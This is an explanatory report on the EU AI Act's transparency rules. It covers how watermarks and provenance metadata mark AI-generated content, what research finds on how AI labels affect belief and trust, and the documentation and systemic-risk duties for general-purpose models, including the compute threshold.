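*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) explains that an image file consists of several blocks of data. One block holds the pixels, and others can hold information about the picture, called metadata. When an AI tool generates a picture, it can write a record of the tool's name and the time into the file. It then computes a short digital summary of the picture and signs the record with a key that only the generator's company holds. Anyone's software can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the picture or the record.

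The most prominent standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its records are called Content Credentials, and camera makers use them too. They can hold a lot of detail and are hard to forge. But the record is stored alongside the picture in the file, so it can be removed and the picture can circulate without it.

A watermark is a pattern of slight changes to an image's pixel values that people cannot see but a detector can find. Some systems add it to the finished image, while others build it into the random noise the model starts from. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with its watermark, SynthID, by May 2026, according to PPC Land.

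A watermark holds less information than metadata but usually survives more handling. It may also contain an identifier that leads back to a lost metadata record, as heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* describes. Content can lose both in ordinary use, and people who want to hide its origin can remove them.

### How a text watermark works

Text copied into an email loses its file metadata and has no pixels to adjust, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates the probability of each possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, so the model uses a random number to choose between them.

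Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe a simple scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. With half the vocabulary favoured at each step, it works like this:

1. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is favoured. The halves change from one token to the next.
2. The model makes the favoured tokens slightly more likely before it picks one.
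3. A detector with the same key works out which tokens were favoured at each step and counts how many of them the text contains.

A person who doesn't know the key will use favoured tokens about half the time, by chance. In a text of n tokens, the expected count is n/2 and the standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically stray from that, is √n/2. The detector expresses the excess as a z-score:

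z = (favoured tokens − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

Suppose the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens from 50% to 60%, and the detector's threshold allows it to flag at most 1% of unmarked texts.

| Length in tokens | Favoured tokens expected by chance | Favoured tokens in a typical marked text | z-score | Marked texts the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 1.4 | about 16% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 2.8 | about 69% |
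| 800 | 400 | 480 | 5.7 | over 99% |

The detector cannot classify the shortest text, which has 30 favoured tokens out of 50, because about one in ten unmarked texts of that length would have at least as many. The chance that an unmarked text of 800 tokens would have at least 480 is about one in 100 million. The excess of favoured tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length, so a text has to be four times as long to double its z-score.

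Anthropic and Google use a more refined method called SynthID-Text. The model first draws several candidate tokens using its ordinary probabilities. Each candidate gets a score from the key, and the higher score advances in each round of a knockout tournament. In one setting, this leaves the overall probability of each word unchanged and replaces only the source of randomness. Anthropic compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are no worse, but someone who knows pi could later recognise the sequence.

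### The 200-token threshold

The Transparency Code requires signatories to watermark plain text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). That is about 150 English words. In the worked example, the detector would still miss roughly three in ten watermarked texts of that length.

Real watermarks can do worse, because often only one next token is right. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right continuation is "Mathematica", so the key cannot affect the word choice. When Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely available models, the detector caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400, again with a false alarm rate of 1%.

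How reliably a text watermark can be detected also depends on the language. OpenAI tested its own watermark on 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. At the same false-alarm rate, detection ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. The company then strengthened the watermark in languages below 60%, which raised detection rates there.

Editing weakens the signal further. *Watermarking* by Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) simulates marked texts with a tenth of their tokens changed after generation. The detector could confirm the mark in 90% of texts at 3,200 tokens but only 24% at 200 tokens, where about two-thirds of the results were inconclusive. The researchers warn against treating the Code's threshold as a promise that anyone can reliably detect a mark at that length. The short texts people are most likely to argue about, such as product reviews or single messages,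 are the hardest to judge.

### What the Transparency Code asks of providers

Six independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The part for providers starts from the finding that no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements for every kind of content. Signatories must therefore use at least two layers of marking where one is not enough. For images, audio and video, this generally means signed metadata and a watermark. One layer is enough for plain text and for AI built into a closed physical product.

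Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if its detector is expensive to run. According to Delbianco and colleagues, signatories of the Code may limit access to text detectors while the results could mislead people, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can still use them.

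At present, someone with a suspicious picture may have to try several companies' detectors. Signatories must make their watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared detector or a readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use.

The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the first draft would have placed firm obligations on signatories that develop the underlying models. The final Code only encourages them to mark output at the model level, because Article 50 applies to systems rather than models. Methods for recognising AI content that has lost its marks are optional, because the drafters did not consider them mature enough.

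The European Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, found the Code adequate in July 2026. Signatories can rely on its measures to show that they comply. Other providers must show that their own measures are adequate, and different national authorities may assess them individually, according to the Commission.

The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the provider section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, Midjourney and Stability AI, which all offer image generators, are not on the list. They have the same legal duty but would have to show compliance another way. Google signed with reservations. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, worries that the rules add complexity while the technology is still developing, and that overlapping labels could confuse people.

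### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google comply

| Company | Images and other files | Text | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Content Credentials on supported files | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | Anyone for files; approved organisations for text |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials and SynthID on images; SynthID on audio; Content Credentials on PDFs | Its own watermark, textGrain, for ChatGPT in the EU | Anyone for images, audio and PDFs; approved research institutions for text |
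| Google | SynthID, with Content Credentials in a growing number of products | SynthID | Anyone for images, through the Gemini app |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks on older models as well as those released since August. The company marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI limits its text watermark to one region for ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with "significant limitations".

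Businesses that build products on these models need to check whether text is watermarked by default. A start-up in Lisbon that sells a writing assistant is the provider of that assistant. If it uses OpenAI's programming interface (API), it has to switch on the text watermark itself or find another way to comply. Anthropic's supported models already include the watermark. Google's customers have had trouble finding out whether its API watermarks text. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a reply confirms that it does and apologises for an earlier reply that said the opposite.

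### How many image generators mark their output

Rijsbosch and colleagues' 2025 audit of 50 widely used image generators, done before the duty applied, showed the gap between large developers and the businesses that build on their models. The researchers made at least two pictures with each generator, usually one of "a PhD student" and one of Donald Trump at McDonald's, and searched the files, documentation and any available code for machine-readable marks.

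| Type of system | Systems with marks |
|---|---|
| Companies using their own models | 8 of 10 |
| Systems using another company's model through an API | 6 of 15 |
| Tools on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 2 of 10 |
| Systems using others' models under their own brand | 3 of 15 |
| Total | 19 of 50 (38%) |

Five of the 19 marked only some of their images. Metadata was the most common method, although it is the easier one to lose. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the team could not detect secret watermarks that had no public detector. Outside Hugging Face, only three of the 40 systems listed a provider in an EU country, which will make enforcement harder.

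In the September 2026 upload test on social media platforms, nearly all the test files contained detectable signs of their origin, which suggests that marking is now common among popular tools. The test provides little evidence about the small apps that mostly left their images unmarked in 2025.

### Whether watermarks make text worse

Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 provoked an angry response, and some users cancelled their subscriptions. Many objected that interfering with word choice must make the writing worse. 404 Media argued that Anthropic treats code as needing to be exact but the words in prose as interchangeable. It also objected that the people who judged the quality of watermarked text were data scientists or people who ask AI to write for them, rather than people who care about writing.

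Two of the Code's co-chairs rejected the charge. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics, said quality suffers only in very short texts. She said the drafters therefore discussed a threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens.

The available measurements mostly support her. Google compared nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot, with and without a watermark, and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Nemecek and colleagues, who had no stake in the product, had two open models answer 500 questions once with the SynthID-Text watermark and twice without it. Another AI model then compared the answers, which were not labelled as marked or unmarked. The marked answers scored 50.1% for one model and 51.5% for the other, where 50% means no preference. On a standard measure of how predictable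 text is, adding the watermark made no more difference than running the model again without it.

With one model, watermarked programs passed their tests slightly less often than unmarked ones (60.7% compared with 63.8%). With the other, there was no measurable loss. The detector could barely tell watermarked code from unmarked code, so users and providers would both gain little from watermarking it.

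These tests do not resolve 404 Media's point about who judges the writing, because neither clicks nor an AI judge can replace a careful reader. But an unmarked model also chooses between "overcast" and "grey" at random, so a reader who dislikes that is objecting to AI writing in general, and removing the watermark would not address that objection. A stronger concern is that using one fixed key makes a model's answers to the same question more alike, even if each answer is as good as before. Developers can reduce this effect, and OpenAI says it built textGrain partly to control it better.

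### The theoretical limits

Researchers proved in 2024 that strong watermarking is impossible in general. Under fairly broad assumptions, no watermark can both preserve quality and withstand every capable attacker. A second result concerns how well any detector can separate AI text from human text. Delbianco and colleagues give it as

AUROC ≤ ½ + d − d²/2

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The letter d stands for the distance between the two kinds of text, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. The best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.875 if d is 0.5, but only 0.595 if d is 0.1. A watermark helps because it increases this distance, but editing the text reduces it again.

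Marking can still be useful despite both results, because most people who forward an AI-generated picture are not trying to defeat a detector. The Act also asks only for what is technically feasible. Delbianco and colleagues argue that providers should state which texts their detectors can judge and how often the detectors are wrong. In their proposal, the provider first collects detector scores for texts known to be marked or unmarked. The detector then compares a new text's score with both groups and reports whether the evidence supports the presence of a watermark, does not support it, or is inconclusive.

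In their simulation, about 1% of unmarked texts were wrongly reported as marked, the limit they had set. As they changed the marked texts more heavily, the detector mostly reported "inconclusive" instead of giving false answers, but only when the comparison texts had been changed similarly. A detector calibrated on unedited text missed at least 80% of marked texts in which 15% of the tokens had changed. A provider cannot know how much someone has edited a text found online, so even an honestly reported "not supported" result could mislead.

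### What a mark proves and who can check it

A watermark shows that an AI system probably processed a text, but not who wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could carry an AI mark after Claude has tidied or translated it. Anthropic replies that proofreading changes so few words that the mark will often be undetectable, but confirms that translations carry the mark because Claude chooses every word. A teacher therefore can't rely on a watermark, or the lack of one, to determine whether a pupil cheated on an essay.

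Nemecek and colleagues consider the lack of independent verification a bigger problem than watermarking itself. Outsiders could inspect the text to confirm one of Anthropic's assurances, that it contains no hidden characters. They could not test the watermark's effect on Claude's own writing, because they could not compare marked and unmarked output. Nor could they confirm that the watermark does not identify users. If a company secretly gave each customer a different key, it could trace a text by checking which key matched, and the text would look the same to everyone else. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key contains information about users.

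The team wants companies to release matched samples and disclose their settings. It also calls for accredited auditors, a common test procedure and a shared way to query detectors. The Act doesn't explicitly require any of these, but the Code already covers part of the shared query system through its February 2027 deadline. Access has improved since the team wrote in September. Anthropic now offers its text detector to eligible researchers. OpenAI is working with researchers at Cornell, ETH Zurich and a Slovak institute, and plans to release textGrain as open source. These steps allow more outside testing, but the companies still decide who may test and on what terms, and outside researchers cannot audit how a company manages its keys.

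Most people will not be able to check a text at all. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and notes that someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The problem is smaller for pictures, because platforms can turn the marks into visible labels and anyone can use the public detectors. For text, a newspaper that wants to know whether a reader's letter came from a chatbot can apply to use Anthropic's detector, but OpenAI currently accepts only institutions that study the technology.

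## What labels do to belief and trust

Article 50 assumes that people who know content is artificial will adjust their trust in it correctly. Suppose a voter sees a realistic AI-generated picture of a flooded town, with a caption that accuses the mayor of ignoring flood warnings. A label helps her only if she notices it, understands it, and changes her judgement in the right direction. The last step is hard because the picture is no evidence of a flood, but the mayor may still have ignored warnings, so she needs to check that claim some other way. She also shouldn't assume that an unlabelled picture is genuine.

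### Whether people notice and understand a label

Most experiments make labels easier to notice than they are in real life. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans each looked at a single social media post with a misleading AI image. Some posts had a small banner under the image. Some participants said they had missed the banner at first, and more people would probably miss it while scrolling through a feed.

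Labelling a chatbot as AI may have little effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. A permanent banner identifying it as AI did not significantly change how they perceived it, including how much they trusted it, perhaps because they already knew what it was.

People usually believe a label they have read. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short political message written by an AI. Of those who saw an AI label, 94.6% believed the label. Of those who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

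Many people also infer too much from a label. On average, participants in Wittenberg's experiments said that the label "AI-generated" helped them at least somewhat to judge whether a post was true, although it describes only how the picture was made. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that readers doubted labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or a person had written them, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. A newspaper that uses AI only to shorten a headline could therefore lose as much credibility as one that lets AI write the whole article.

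### How much a label changes belief

Labels slightly lower belief in misleading pictures. In the first of Wittenberg's experiments, the "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (SD); researchers usually call 0.2 SD a small effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a larger effect among 877 German Instagram users. Each viewed 12 posts, half with AI images and half with real news photographs, and rated whether the event in the picture had happened. The label lowered ratings of AI images by 0.27 SD, or about 9% of the rating scale.

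The most representative evidence on text labels comes from Britain. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a mid-2024 experiment in which a random sample of 3,861 adults saw a news article about universal basic income. For about half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation.

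The American experiment on political messages also found that labels did not detectably change how much the messages persuaded people. The messages argued for four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so it is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. But the label described the author as an "expert" AI model, which may have made the messages more credible than a plain "AI-generated" label would. The result does not necessarily mean that labelling failed. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and readers have no reason to resist a sound argument just because a machine wrote it.

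The evidence on deepfakes of politicians is more worrying. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* that the videos still influenced people who had received a warning. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands. Viewers found deepfakes far less believable than genuine material, but the videos damaged the politicians' reputations anyway. People can apparently think less of a politician because of a speech they accept is fake.

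### True content loses credibility and unlabelled content gains it

An experiment needs both true and false claims, and both real photographs and AI images, to show whether labels move belief in the right direction. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge the claims in 24 social media posts. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on every AI image, and a third group saw the wrong labelling on one in three posts.

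Labels helped people reject false claims illustrated by AI images. Participants rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated by AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated by real photographs. They seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that it was true.

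The researchers also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones overall, using a standard score:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that someone accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A person who accepts true and false claims equally often scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The drop is small and only just statistically significant, but the result gives no evidence that labels help people tell true claims from false ones.

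A larger pair of experiments, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, found similar side effects among 11,044 people who evaluated political news posts. Labels reduced belief in posts and willingness to share them even when the claims were true, and labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes a study of science posts in which labels could make false posts more credible and correct ones less so.

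Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that few news agencies illustrate true stories with realistic AI images, so the loss of belief in true claims probably does little damage to news photography at present. The gain in belief for unlabelled content could matter more, since most content has no label. Researchers first found this "implied truth effect" with fact-checking labels, where readers assumed that unmarked stories had passed a check. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. But Altay and Gilardi did not find it for AI labels on headlines.

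### A feed in which half the AI images have labels

Suppose a feed has 100 pictures, of which 40 are AI-generated and 60 are photographs. Half of the AI pictures have labels. People who want to deceive have a reason to avoid labels, so 18 of the 30 harmless AI pictures are labeled but only 2 of the 10 misleading ones are. Six of the photographs also mislead because their captions are false.

| Type of picture | Labelled | Unlabelled |
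|---|---|---|
| Harmless AI picture | 18 | 12 |
| Misleading AI picture | 2 | 8 |
| Photograph with an accurate caption | 0 | 54 |
| Photograph with a false caption | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

Of the 80 unlabelled pictures, 20 (25%) are AI-generated, but a reader might infer that all 80 are photographs. In general, if a share p of the pictures in a feed are AI-generated and a share c of those are labelled, the AI-generated share of the unlabelled pictures is p(1 − c) ÷ (1 − pc).

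She might also wrongly infer that unlabelled pictures in this feed are less likely to mislead than labelled ones. Of the 80 unlabelled pictures, 14 are misleading (17.5%), compared with 2 of the 20 labelled ones (10%). Better coverage would reduce the error about origin, but even perfect coverage would leave the six falsely captioned photographs without a label.

The German experiment resembles this feed, because participants in the labelled groups saw labels on exactly half of the AI images. Their ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.057 SD, about a fifth of the direct effect of a label. Some extra confidence was reasonable, because real photographs made up half of all the images but two-thirds of the unlabelled ones. The rise was clearer for real photographs than for unlabelled AI images, where it was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference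 between the two. Pawelczyk and colleagues still warn that a small increase in belief could do real harm across a whole platform, where many misleading images will have no label.

### Trust in people who disclose their use of AI

A label can also change what people think of whoever published the content. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people and organisations who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less than those who did not. The experiments had more than 3,000 participants in total (Dibia, 2026, *Is This Book AI-Generated?*). According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust also fell among people who often used AI themselves.

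Schilke and Reimann attribute the trust penalty for disclosing AI use to a loss of legitimacy, because people see using AI as a departure from how the work ought to be done. This gives honest users a reason to keep quiet. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* explains the risk of doing so, reporting the pair's finding that people are trusted even less when someone else exposes their AI use. A legal duty strengthens the case for disclosure, but a designer who obeys it still competes with others who hide their use of AI and may never be caught.

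Disclosing AI use does not always lower trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested disclosures on news articles and found that a detailed disclosure lowered readers' trust but a one-line disclosure did not. Both made readers more likely to check the sources. For Article 50 to work, readers need to respond in roughly this way, because checking sources lets them reject false stories without also rejecting true ones.

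### Labels about origin and labels about harm

Article 50 requires labels that describe how content was made, while other labels warn that content may mislead. Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two kinds and found that warnings generally had a stronger effect. In their first experiment, the label "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 SD and "False" by 0.23 SD, compared with 0.14 SD for "AI-generated", though the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" was not statistically significant. In their second experiment, a label that combined "AI-generated" with a warning lowered belief by 0.34 SD.

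The labels differed more in their effect on sharing. The label "AI-generated" on its own did not significantly reduce people's stated willingness to share a post in either experiment, whereas the other labels in the first experiment did. But it gave people a better understanding of how the picture was made than a bare warning did.

In the German experiment, the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered ratings by almost the same amount, 0.27 and 0.28 SD. But the small print under "Misleading" also identified the image as AI-generated, so the experiment did not test a warning alone. Explicit warnings about the chatbot's flattery slightly reduced trust, by at most 0.18 SD, but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice.

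Warnings are harder to require by law because somebody must first establish that a post is misleading. In Wittenberg's experiments, journalists or fact-checkers had already done this. The deployer of an AI system knows whether a picture is artificial, but is unlikely to call its own advertisement misleading. A regulator that judged every post would be deciding what is true. It therefore makes sense for the Act to require labels about origin, and for platforms to add warnings to the much smaller number of posts that fact-checkers have examined.

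A label could also explain why someone used AI. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) tested a system in which creators mark the altered parts of an image and state their purpose. The system helped the study's 15 viewers notice partial edits, but viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust the content. The study is too small to show how most people would respond.

### The right to know

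Another argument for labels is that people are entitled to know whether a person or a machine made what they are looking at, regardless of how the label affects their beliefs or what they do with the information. Someone may prefer to buy from human illustrators, or feel differently about a letter of condolence if a chatbot wrote it. Neither reaction depends on whether the content is accurate. In the same way, shoppers can want to know whether eggs came from caged hens without thinking the eggs taste different.

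Many people want this information. After the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% of participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% did not. About two-thirds of participants in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* preferred detailed disclosures, even though these were the ones that lowered trust. Gallegos and colleagues found no effect on persuasion but accept that labels may help people choose what to read.

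A right to know is a good reason to label content even if the label changes nobody's mind, but it supports only part of the Act's case for labelling. The Act's recitals also refer to the risk that artificial content poses to elections and public debate, and a right to know is not evidence that labels reduce that risk. A right to know also fits poorly with the exemption for AI-written text that an editor has reviewed.

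### What years of exposure might change

People in these experiments saw labels for only a few minutes. Wittenberg and colleagues measured belief after a short distracting task, and Wang and colleagues showed each person one article once. Neither study can show whether people who see labels every day stop noticing them or gradually learn what they mean.

Familiarity with generative AI may reduce the label's effect. In the British experiment, about half of the participants first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points less for them than for the others, a difference about as large as the average effect. In mid-2024, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. If more people are familiar with it now, the penalty may already be smaller, which would reduce the harm to true content but also weaken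 labels as a warning about false content.

Labelling mistakes could also change people's behaviour. Most participants in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues expected users to lose trust in labels after discovering errors. Yet 67.3% of those who saw only correct labels thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images, so people may lose trust in an accurate system too. People also suspect AI use when there are no labels. Dibia examined 863 critical Amazon reviews and found that the reviewer suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of them. For gardening books, the share was 5.7%.

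Longer studies could follow the same people for several years in countries with and without a labelling duty. Researchers would still struggle to separate the effect of the labels from that of AI itself, because the amount and quality of AI content will change over the same period.

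## General-purpose models: documentation and systemic risk

A start-up that sells an interview chatbot often did not build the language model inside it. If the model generates false claims about applicants, the start-up can add filters and warnings, but it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. Chapter V of the Act therefore places duties on the model's developer, regardless of what others build with it.

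### Why the negotiators added the chapter

The Commission's 2021 draft based duties only on an AI system's intended purpose. A start-up building on another company's general-purpose model would therefore have been responsible for a model it could not examine, while the model's developer might have had no duties.

The Council's position of December 2022 would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details to a later Commission act. The Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted developers of "foundation models", its term for the same kind of technology, to reduce risks to health, rights, the environment and democracy before release. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on these models and proposed codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France had a young model developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had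 one in Aleph Alpha.

Under the final deal, every provider of a general-purpose model has documentation and disclosure duties, but only providers of the most capable models also have safety duties. The legislators left most of the detail to a code of practice, which companies may choose to sign.

### What every provider must disclose

Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. The start-up could therefore adapt a large model to job interviews without taking on the duties of the model's developer.

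Article 53 sets out four duties:

| Duty | Who receives the information | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design, size, training methods, data, computation and energy use |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Those firms | Capabilities, limits, acceptable uses and how to integrate the model |
| Copyright policy | No general duty to publish it | How the provider complies with EU copyright law |
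| Summary of training content | The public | Main datasets and other sources of training data |

The second duty matters most to the start-up, because it will need to describe the chatbot's limits to its own customers. Model providers that sign the voluntary GPAI Code commit to answering further questions from such firms within 14 days if the firms need the answers to understand the model or comply with the Act.

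The copyright duty builds on an older EU rule that lets companies copy publicly accessible works for data mining unless the owner has opted out. A newspaper can opt out with a file called robots.txt, which gives instructions to web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. To block a particular crawler, the newspaper has to know its name. Uuk reports that signatories have committed to publish which crawlers they use and to notify affected rightsholders automatically when this information changes.

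The training summary follows a template from the AI Office. Providers name their large public datasets and say whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data. For material scraped from the web, they list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small firms. A publisher could therefore learn that a developer scraped its website heavily. The template does not require a list of individual works, partly to protect trade secrets, so a novelist could not learn from the summary whether the training data included her book.

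Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Their providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU.

### What providers have disclosed so far

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many providers gave only cursory information about their training data and some gave none. In August 2026 the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said these companies had either not published the training summary or not answered earlier informal questions.

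Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, so a missing summary is not always a breach. This extra time does not apply to newer models.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computation they used and what happened after release.

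The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change, since the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies. A low score also does not show that a company broke the law, because the Index measures public disclosure, while the Act requires companies to give most of the documentation to regulators and business customers. Low scores do suggest that companies won't publish much about training data unless they have to, and the summary is the only one of the four duties that requires them to publish such information.

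### What "systemic risk" means

In banking, systemic risk usually means that the failure of one institution could bring down others. The Act uses the phrase differently. Article 3(65) defines it through several conditions:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A risk that any small model poses equally, such as writing rude emails, does not qualify.
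- It must have a "significant impact on the Union market". The impact may come from the models' reach, meaning how widely people and businesses use them.
- Alternatively, the impact may come from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The harm need not have happened yet.
- The effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products that others build on it.

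Suppose a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and earlier models could not. The risk comes from an advanced capability, the harm to public health is foreseeable, and thousands of products built on the model could offer the same help. A weak model that gives bad dating advice to millions of people also has wide reach, but its advice does not depend on advanced capabilities. It is less clear whether this second model could ever count as posing a systemic risk, because Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model whose "impact" is equivalent to that of the most capable models.

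The standard in the first condition rises as the field advances. A model that leads the field one year may be ordinary two years later, so a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Regulators cannot easily measure "high-impact capabilities", so Article 51 adds a numerical shortcut. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers. For a typical language model, a common approximation is

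training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Each parameter requires about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

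6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the threshold. With the same amount of data, a model would cross the line at about 107 billion parameters.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the computation threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

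### Objections to counting computation

The most common objection to the threshold is that training computation does not reliably reflect a model's abilities. A few months after Llama 3.1, Meta released Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, and said that it performed about as well as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Training the smaller model on roughly 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The presumption therefore covers only the larger of two models with similar abilities. Better training methods will keep producing such cases. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work well.

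The threshold also excludes computation after training. Many newer models give better answers if they work on a question for longer, and a company can greatly increase this computation without adding to the training total. The threshold does not measure how many people use a model or what tools it can control, either.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold can also cover too many models. As chips become cheaper, more developers will exceed it with models that are no longer among the most advanced. The Commission can adjust the threshold without new legislation, but it will have to do so repeatedly.

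Defenders such as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, also writing in 2024, recommend computation as a first filter rather than a measure of danger. A developer can estimate it with almost no effort before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. This is a good argument for using a threshold to trigger closer examination. The Act goes a little further by imposing the full safety duties on providers of models above the threshold unless they persuade the Commission otherwise.

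The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the model's size, the quality of its data, its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

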